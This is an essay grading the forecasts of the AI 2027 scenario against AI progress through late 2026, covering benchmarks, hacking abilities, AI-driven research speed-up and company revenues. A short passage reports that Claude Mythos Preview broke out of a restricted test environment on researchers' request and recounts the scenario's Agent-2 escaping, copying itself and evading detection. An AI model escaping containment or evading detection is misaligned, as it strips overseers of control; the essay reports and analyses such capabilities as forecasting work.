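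AI 2027 describes Agent-1 in more detail than Agent-0. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex matched Agent-1's release date and strengths, but fell short of its 80% on OSWorld. aivancity's *Agent-Based AI* gives GPT-5.3-Codex 64.7%, and Build Fast with AI's *GPT-5.3 Codex vs Claude Opus vs Kimi* puts it 8 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. McGuinness's *A Preview of Claude Mythos* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then scored 75% and Claude Mythos Preview 79.6%. The remaining gap of 0.4 points is negligible on a test whose tasks keep changing. On that measure, a model reached Agent-1's level in April 2026, about a week after the end of "early 2026".

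Measured by time horizon, real models match Agent-0 and Agent-1 much less well. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's grading, a reader estimated from the project's graph that Agent-1 needed an 80% time horizon of between 40 and 167 hours. The reader argued that by this standard neither Agent-0 nor Agent-1 existed yet, and asked why the project had graded most descriptions of Agent-1 as correct. The question is fair, since even Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of only about three hours. But the graph implies that Agent-1 could complete four in five week-long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the story's description of it as "bad at even simple long-horizon tasks". The written description is the better guide to what AI 2027 predicted for early 2026, and the February models resemble it.

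In AI 2027, Agent-1 helps OpenBrain internally for months before the public can use it. This long delay did not happen in 2025. Another commenter estimated that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed Claude Opus 4.5 by 73 days. One of the scenario's authors agreed that the gap between internal and public use was very small and said he had forgotten to mention it in the grading.

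### Could models play games they had never seen?

AI 2027's example of Agent-1's weakness was accurate when Agent-1 was due. In February 2026, *AI GameStore* (2026) tested models on 100 games made for people. The best model's geometric mean score was 8.5% of the median human score. A few very low scores can pull a geometric mean down sharply. For example, a model that scores 20% of the human level on two-thirds of the games and the minimum of 1% on the rest has a geometric mean of only about 7%. The actual results were roughly similar, with models scoring between 10% and 30% of the human level on most games where they made progress. They did worst on games that required several abilities at once.

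ARC-AGI-3 is a purer test of learning something new. It consists of abstract puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid, without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and each level combines the game's rules in harder ways. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the best AI model scored 0.50%.

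The score measures how efficiently a player learns as well as how far it gets. As *Schema* (2026) sets out, each completed level l earns

l × min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. The points are then divided by the sum of all the level numbers in the game, and the result can't exceed the share that the completed levels make up of that sum. Suppose an AI completes the first three of six levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline. It earns (1 + 2 + 3) × ¼ = 1.5 points out of 21, or about 7%. A low score can therefore hide a good deal of partial success, although 0.50% leaves little room for it.

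Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI blamed part of this low score on the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

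OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of losing them. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. The model's earlier score was therefore low partly because the test setup made it forget. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize later adopted a second harness with both features.

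GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness in September 2026, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised press reports, including TNW's own, that compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for one summer.

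At its highest reasoning setting and with the memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the run on the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

Models also improved at commercial games. OpenAI cited a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. This is close to AI 2027's example, although the model could have read a great deal about the first Slay the Spire. In August 2026, *FM-Bench* (2026) compared models with six people who were new to its game, a 20-year management simulation with competing agents. Four of the six people failed before the end, and the best finished 16 points behind Claude Fable 5. Six players are too few to represent people in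 general, and these players were better than the models at some things, such as changing a failing policy.

The particular weakness that AI 2027 gave Agent-1 had largely gone by September 2026. On this point, the public models of autumn 2026 were ahead of those in the scenario, where the public still uses Agent-1 and its cheaper version at the end of that year. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on "lots of video games" but doesn't release it to the public. Astra's result doesn't mean that models can handle any long task, however. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

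### Hacking and bioweapons

AI companies base a model's safeguards partly on the risk level they assign it. OpenAI's "High" level and Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) both require stronger safeguards. For biological risks, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI first treated a model as High in July, when it released ChatGPT agent. Both releases came before late 2025, when Agent-1 appears in AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project concluded that bioweapon capabilities seemed on track.

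A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that the companies had assigned these levels as precautions. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and OpenAI had said it expected upcoming models to reach High. The commenter added that the studies behind these decisions mostly looked at help for novices. There was much less evidence that a model could make a novice capable enough to be dangerous, improve their work in a laboratory or get an expert past the hardest steps. The objection is sound, because the levels show that companies took the danger seriously at about the time AI 2027 expected, but they don't establish that real models could give terrorists substantial help, as AI 2027 claimed Agent-1 could.

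The evidence on hacking is stronger because a model can demonstrate it safely. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity in February 2026, on time for Agent-1's release. In April, Anthropic's security researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The researchers said that these abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* points out that this closely matches the scenario, where Agent-1's hacking abilities come from its training in coding and web browsing.

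Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to test whether Mythos Preview was unusual. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure only how well a model can write working attacks.

OpenBrain promises that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests. Anthropic used other safeguards as well as refusals. It first limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software. When it released the public version, Claude Fable 5, it redirected some requests to a less powerful model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic also decided to keep business customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse.

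### Was Mythos Preview an early Agent-2?

The claim that Agent-2 arrived about a year early comes from *AI 2027 tracker*, a LessWrong post by an independent reader who follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. The post notes that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities as a side effect of learning to code and reason, and says AI 2027 predicted this for Agent-2 in early 2027. But the scenario's passage about hacking as a side effect describes Agent-1 in late 2025, which would make Mythos Preview a few months late.

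The scenario's February 2027 chapter better supports the comparison. In it, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. A model that finds thousands of serious vulnerabilities in heavily tested software seems closer to this than to a merely "good hacker". If so, this one ability came about ten months early, which is a much weaker claim than calling the whole model an early Agent-2.

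Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview also resembles OpenBrain's decision to restrict Agent-2, but OpenBrain keeps its model secret. Only about 200 of its researchers and 50 officials, plus some Chinese spies, know what Agent-2 can do. Anthropic published a long report on Mythos Preview the day it announced the model. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company released a model of the same class to everyone on 9 June, two months after that announcement.

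Agent-2 could also escape, copy itself to other servers and avoid detection without human help. Mythos Preview got out of a restricted test environment after researchers told it to try, but FutureSearch judged that it had not reached Agent-2's level. Breaking out once on request is much easier than surviving afterwards, which would require finding and keeping computers to run on.

There is no public evidence that Mythos Preview's weights changed every day or that it tripled the speed of algorithmic progress, the properties that matter most to AI 2027's argument. When a commenter counted frequent retraining against the scenario's record for 2025, a co-author replied that AI Futures Project had placed continual learning in early 2027, so its absence in April 2026 was not a missed prediction. That absence still counts against equating Mythos Preview with Agent-2. So does compute, since Kokotajlo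 and colleagues expected even the early version of Agent-2, in late 2026, to have used 10²⁸ FLOP.

According to the passage quoted in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely, often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models. This resembles how OpenBrain's researchers become managers of AI teams, but the passage doesn't show how much faster the research went.

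Commentators also disagreed about whether Mythos Preview marked a general acceleration. It appeared only two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes, outperformed it broadly. Naam replied that Anthropic had merely caught up, since its earlier models had been well below OpenAI's on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether this analysis meant much. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the comparison was meaningful but preferred to compare Claude models with one another, which showed a real break in the trend. He also noted that Anthropic's own test for acceleration measures past progress, so any help that Mythos Preview gave to research would show up only months later.

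*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated what would happen if the jump started a new trend, with the time horizon doubling every month. Starting at 87 hours, it would reach 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The post called this unlikely, and METR's November results, reportedly about one working week for the newest models, have confirmed that. Mythos Preview was an unusually large step, especially in hacking, but it did not start a trend of monthly doubling.

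### How far behind were rivals and open models?

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, compared with OpenBrain's three to nine months in the scenario. A commenter complained that the project had not named the leader, and argued that there might not be one because each company was ahead in different areas.

Mythos Preview supports the commenter's point. It was less than five points ahead of GPT-5.4 on OSWorld but had a larger lead in hacking. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tested it, estimated that competitors would need six to eighteen months to develop similar abilities. Epoch AI's index suggests a shorter lead. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and the later GPT-5.5 was at least two months ahead, so they were at most about five months of normal progress apart. That is within AI 2027's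 range, but only for one skill.

OpenBrain can hold back Agent-2 partly because its competitors are months behind. A company with only a small lead would soon lose customers to rivals with public models if it kept its best model private.

AI 2027 predicted that an open-weights model would match Agent-0 by early 2026. Whether one did depends on which real model counts as Agent-0. A commenter on *How did Leo do*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a different set of forecasts, put the Chinese open models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen about three to six months behind the frontier in 2026. With that lag, an open model would have matched GPT-5 between November 2025 and February 2026, which is on time if GPT-5 was Agent-0. If Agent-0 was Claude Opus 4.5, the match would have come between late February and late May 2026, which is probably late.

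Quesma's results on one small test fit the earlier dates. Z.ai's open-weights model GLM-4.7 passed 13% of attempts, and GPT-5.1, released 40 days earlier, passed 14%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 29%. The test had only 23 tasks, too few to show how far behind open models were in general. The prediction came true if Agent-0 corresponds to an ordinary leading model of autumn 2025, but is doubtful if it corresponds to the best coding model of that year.

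## Has AI sped up AI research as much as the scenario said?

In early 2026, AI was probably speeding up AI research less than AI 2027 had forecast. By the autumn, the speedup may have matched or exceeded the forecast, at least at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic kept most of the evidence secret.

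AI 2027 forecast an AI research multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, rising to between 1.9 and 2 by the end of the year.

### Why faster coding speeds up research less

If AI doubles the speed of coding, the research multiplier is much lower than 2, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes a share c of the time that a project needs, and AI makes coding u times as fast. The whole project then goes

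1 ÷ (1 − c + c/u)

times as fast. For example, coding might take 40% of a 100-day project, waiting for experiments to run 30%, and choosing what to try and interpreting the results the other 30%. Doubling the speed of coding cuts the project to 80 days, which is a multiplier of 1.25. To reach 1.5 through coding alone, AI would have to make coding six times as fast. It could never reach 1.9 that way, since the project would still take 60 days if coding took no time at all.

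Experiments compete for a limited number of chips, so researchers who code faster may only make the queue longer. But they may also use the chips better, for example by writing more efficient experiments, so the formula's estimate could be too high or too low.

### Randomised trials

METR's randomised trials are the best evidence on coding because they compare similar tasks with and without AI. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

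In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). AI now seemed to cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, making them about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

The second trial probably understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they chose not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

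The missing tasks could matter a good deal. If AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit but halves the time on the tasks they hold back, and the held-back tasks make up a quarter of their work, the true speed-up is 1.18 instead of 1.04. Even that is far below the coding uplift that a multiplier of 1.5 would require. But the trial ended too early to include most of 2026's agents, and these developers were not doing AI research.

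### What staff report

Employees of AI companies report much larger gains. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cited in February 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2x. The project said this implied a much smaller speed-up for AI research as a whole. A reader pointed out that individual answers ranged from 30% to 700% faster.

In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, covered by The Decoder, the median estimate of coding uplift was 4, which Anthropic itself thought somewhat high. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that staff estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. It argues that employees probably exaggerate, but that the growth is still informative unless they exaggerate more over time. That is possible, since people may expect more of each new model. In August, Kokotajlo put the actual coding uplift at 2, half of what the staff reported.

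The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures came from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

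In the worked example, if AI made all human work 12 times as fast, including choosing and interpreting experiments, the 30 days of waiting would remain. The project would take about 36 days, a multiplier of 2.8. A 12-fold gain for individuals is therefore compatible with a much smaller speedup for a company, although that doesn't mean the 12-fold figure is accurate.

METR has other reasons to distrust surveys. The developers in its first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that its models could not automate research. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". So this survey, which pointed towards slow progress, was weak evidence too.

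In its own survey, published in May, METR (2026) asked about the value of people's work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if people use AI partly for work they would otherwise have skipped because it wasn't worth the time.

To avoid relying on surveys, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge. Under standard economic assumptions, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He also assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. His estimate is also for each researcher's output, and limited computing power would again make the increase in the company's rate of progress smaller.

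### Why uplift got a grade of 17%

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded progress on uplift at 17% of the scenario's pace, the worst result in any category. The score was low mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario was published, rather than because growth was slow in 2025. It lowered that estimate partly because of METR's first trial. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the scenario's start.

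Here is an invented example of how this produces such a low grade. Suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.15 to 1.33 over nine months, while in reality it rises by the same amount, from 1.00 to 1.18. The scenario reached 1.18 after a month and a half, so the pace is 1.5 ÷ 9, or 17%. If both continue to rise at the same rate for another year, reality will still be seven and a half months behind, but the pace will have risen to 64%.

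The 17% fairly measures how far uplift was behind the scenario, but it doesn't reliably show how fast uplift was growing. A commenter was surprised that uplift scored so much worse than time horizons, since both should rise as models improve. The revised starting point explains most of the difference. The commenter also complained that there were hardly any good measurements to grade, which is the more serious problem. One trial of early-2025 tools and a few surveys can't establish the starting level or growth rate precisely.

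### The AI companies' own assessments

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure partly reflects Claude's assessment of itself. The share also doesn't measure how fast the company moves. If Claude did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly, the rest would still take 74% as long as the whole did before, so the company would move at most 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger if Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done.

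OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. The announcement gives no research multiplier.

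Anthropic estimated in the public version of its August risk report that AI had made its research overall significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

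The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, but it still estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets thresholds for the acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

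### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study of the question so far. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and records of how much code the company produced and how much it spent running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

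METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR writes that most of the project's staff share this judgement, though some disagreement remains. They had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

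The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, three of which finished training between July and October.

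The result depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

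METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80% of it, but gives no confidence interval. It is confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which rules out one obvious alternative explanation. But it thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little research entirely on its own, which matches AI 2027's account of 2026.

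The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at vaguer work. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make an ordinary rate look fast later. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models' practical effects grew.

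### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Zvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or chips. Readers therefore have to trust METR's report that it saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident of this, because its view changed several times during the assessment.

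Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

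Other researchers can check part of the index by testing Anthropic's public models, but they can't check the 80% figure, which depends on internal records and interviews. The evidence METR saw also had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different figure.

### Was AI five months ahead of the scenario?

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They concluded that this speed-up was five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

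The 1.7 comes from METR's estimates that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the doubling. Applying the 80% on a logarithmic scale makes AI's contribution a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Treating it as a share of the added speed gives 1.8, so the choice matters little.

AI 2027's multiplier covers only algorithms, so the 1.7, which covers all progress, has to be converted before the two can be compared. The scenario attributes about half of progress to algorithms, so to make all progress 1.7 times as fast, AI has to make algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7). That is above the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026 and below the 3 that Agent-2 provides in January 2027. Comparing 1.7 directly with 1.9 would instead put AI a few months behind schedule.

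By the scenario's round numbers, AI was about two months ahead of it in November, not five. A five-month lead would mean that the scenario doesn't reach an overall speed-up of 1.7 until April 2027. That would require algorithms to contribute about a third of progress or less, or the multiplier to rise more slowly than the scenario indicates. AI is still ahead after the conversion, but the size of its lead depends on assumptions about the scenario as well as on METR's data.

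METR's uncertainty matters even more. The table below applies the same conversion to other values METR gives, assuming that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in each case.

| Total speed-up | AI's contribution to overall progress | Equivalent research multiplier | When the scenario reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low value) | 1.2 | 1.4 | About early 2026 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.6 | About spring 2026 |
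| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.4 | Around the start of 2027 |
| 3 (METR's high value) | 2.4 | 3.8 | After January 2027 |

The low value would leave AI more than half a year behind the scenario. The conversion also assumes that the index rises by equal amounts for equal amounts of underlying progress. If a point has recently become easier to gain, the index will show an acceleration that wouldn't count as one in the scenario.

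Lifland and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which AI had sped up overall progress only 1.2-fold in May. That is equivalent to a multiplier of 1.4, slightly below what AI 2027 had forecast for several months earlier. If both figures are right, AI went from behind schedule to ahead of it in half a year. That change would be important evidence of acceleration, but the two estimates are only weak evidence that it happened, because they are uncertain and were made with different evidence.

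### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, by contrast, find that increased spending and other inputs appear to account for much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data or devote more chips to experiments. METR lists such non-AI factors among the reasons its own estimate may be too high.

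Todd had earlier suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview's jump might come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. METR's access to Anthropic's records makes it less likely that this explains the whole year, though it could still explain one model's jump.

Spending and AI assistance also overlap as explanations for the progress, since some of the extra money pays for running AI agents. In accounting terms this spending is a larger input, but METR could reasonably count the resulting progress as due to AI. The two explanations are alternatives only where the money went to other things, such as staff and data.

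The comparison with AI 2027 depends heavily on how much of the speedup AI caused. If progress has doubled but AI caused only half of the doubling in proportional terms, AI sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.4, which is equivalent to a research multiplier of 1.8. The scenario reaches that multiplier in about October 2026, the month METR assessed.

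## Did company revenue and valuations keep pace?

Revenue grew faster than AI 2027 predicted. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $55 billion, the scenario's year-end figure, by the end of July 2026. Valuations were somewhat behind. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, while the scenario's leading company is worth $2.5 to $3 trillion by the end of the year.

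### How the predicted revenues fit together

Four figures are cited for the leading company's revenue: $18 billion annualized at the end of 2025, $38 billion annualized in September 2026, $55 billion annualized at the end of 2026, and $35 billion for the whole of 2026. All four fit roughly the same growth curve. Going from $18 billion to $55 billion in a year takes growth of about 10% a month. At that rate, annualized revenue reaches $38 billion at the start of September, which matches the figure for that month in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Revenue for the whole year is then about $33 billion, close to the $35 billion in the scenario's panel.

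Dean's compute supplement is inconsistent with this curve and with itself. It forecast revenue of $45 billion for 2026 and annualized revenue of $50 billion by the end of that year. Both could be true only if annualized revenue had already been about $40 billion in January, more than twice the scenario's $18 billion.

Dean based his forecast on OpenAI's past revenue, but he was forecasting for whichever company led the field, so it is fair to compare the scenario with OpenAI at one date and Anthropic at another. If Google or Meta took the lead, only that company's AI revenue would count.

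### OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue

OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded revenue and valuation together at 80% of the scenario's pace. Valuation alone got 44%, so revenue must have got about 116%.

The best figures for 2026 are Anthropic's, because the company had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US stock-market regulator on 2 November, covers the period to the end of September. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives $16.29 billion for the first half, which leaves $4.73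 billion for the first quarter.

OpenAI's filing for a listing is confidential, so its quarterly figures come from press reports compiled in FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026). The table shows each quarter's revenue multiplied by four. The scenario's column assumes steady growth from $18 billion to $55 billion over the year.

| Quarter of 2026 | Scenario's leading company | OpenAI (press reports) | Anthropic (filing) |
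|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $21 billion | $23 billion | $19 billion |
| April to June | $27 billion | $27 billion | $46 billion |
| July to September | $36 billion | No quarterly figure | $68 billion |

OpenAI almost exactly matched the scenario's curve in the first half of the year. Anthropic started slightly below the curve and was far above it by spring.

Most headlines annualized revenue from the latest month instead of a full quarter. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had topped $65 billion by the end of July. The filing supports this, since annualized revenue averaged $68 billion over the whole third quarter. OpenAI's figures are less certain. Bloomberg put its annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August. For late September, the Financial Times reported a figure near $50 billion, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported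 one near $70 billion.

Accounting may explain part of the difference. The Financial Times used OpenAI's net figure, which leaves out the money that goes to the company's partners and that a gross figure includes. But FutureSearch estimates that $70 billion gross would be $60 billion to $65 billion net, which would still leave a gap. Both reports put OpenAI above the scenario's curve, which reaches $42 billion at the end of September.

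The scenario reaches the $55 billion figure at the end of December 2026, 21 months after publication. Anthropic had passed it by the end of July, after 16 months, so its pace was at least 21 ÷ 16, or 1.3, times the scenario's. Booked revenue was also ahead. By 30 September, Anthropic had booked $33.24 billion for the year, and at its average third-quarter rate it would have passed $35 billion around 10 October. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will book about $50 billion in 2026, more than even Dean's $45 billion.

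Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, still above the scenario's 32% a quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

### From 44% of pace to "about on trend"

AI 2027 predicted that its leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion about six months later, in October. Its valuation therefore grew at 0.33 to 0.5 times the predicted pace, depending on the day in June used for the comparison. The AI Futures Project graded the pace at 0.44.

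A few months after that grading, Lifland wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that valuation was "about on trend" compared with the $1 trillion that the scenario depicts for April 2026. Another commenter objected that no AI company was officially worth that much. OpenAI's last funding round, in March 2026, had valued it at $852 billion. Lifland was relying partly on secondary markets, where investors trade stakes in private companies among themselves and where both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached slightly more than $1 trillion. He also mentioned news reports that Anthropic was raising money at a $900 billion valuation.

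An official valuation changes only when a company sells new shares, so it can be months out of date when a business is growing by 10% a month. Secondary-market prices are current, but they may come from small trades by the most enthusiastic buyers. Valuations reported from funding talks are only what a company hopes to get.

The official figure supports most of Lifland's claim even without the secondary markets. If the scenario's valuation grows steadily from $500 billion in mid-June 2025 to $1 trillion in April 2026, it passes $852 billion in early February, ten months after publication. OpenAI reached $852 billion in just under twelve months, about 0.85 times the scenario's pace, so its valuation had largely caught up by March.

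### The prices of November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both sold shares in November, so the latest valuations don't depend on secondary markets or talks.

| Date | Scenario | Completed deals and market prices | Talks and secondary markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $500 billion | OpenAI still below $500 billion | |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI $500 billion | |
| Spring 2026 | $1 trillion | OpenAI $852 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic slightly above $1 trillion |
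| November 2026 | | OpenAI $1.25 trillion, Anthropic about $1.75 trillion | OpenAI sought $1.4 to $1.5 trillion, investors discussed $1.2 to $2 trillion for Anthropic |
| December 2026 | $2.5 to $3 trillion | | |

By 6 November, OpenAI had received about $11 billion in the first part of a round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. NDTV's sources were unnamed, and OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or $1.5 trillion according to two investors cited in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. FutureSearch gives OpenAI about a one-in-thirty chance of going public in 2026, so it will probably end the year without a public share price.

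Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had sold them at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options and restricted shares (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The first trade, at $111.50, briefly made it worth about $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which works out to a valuation of about $1.75 trillion.

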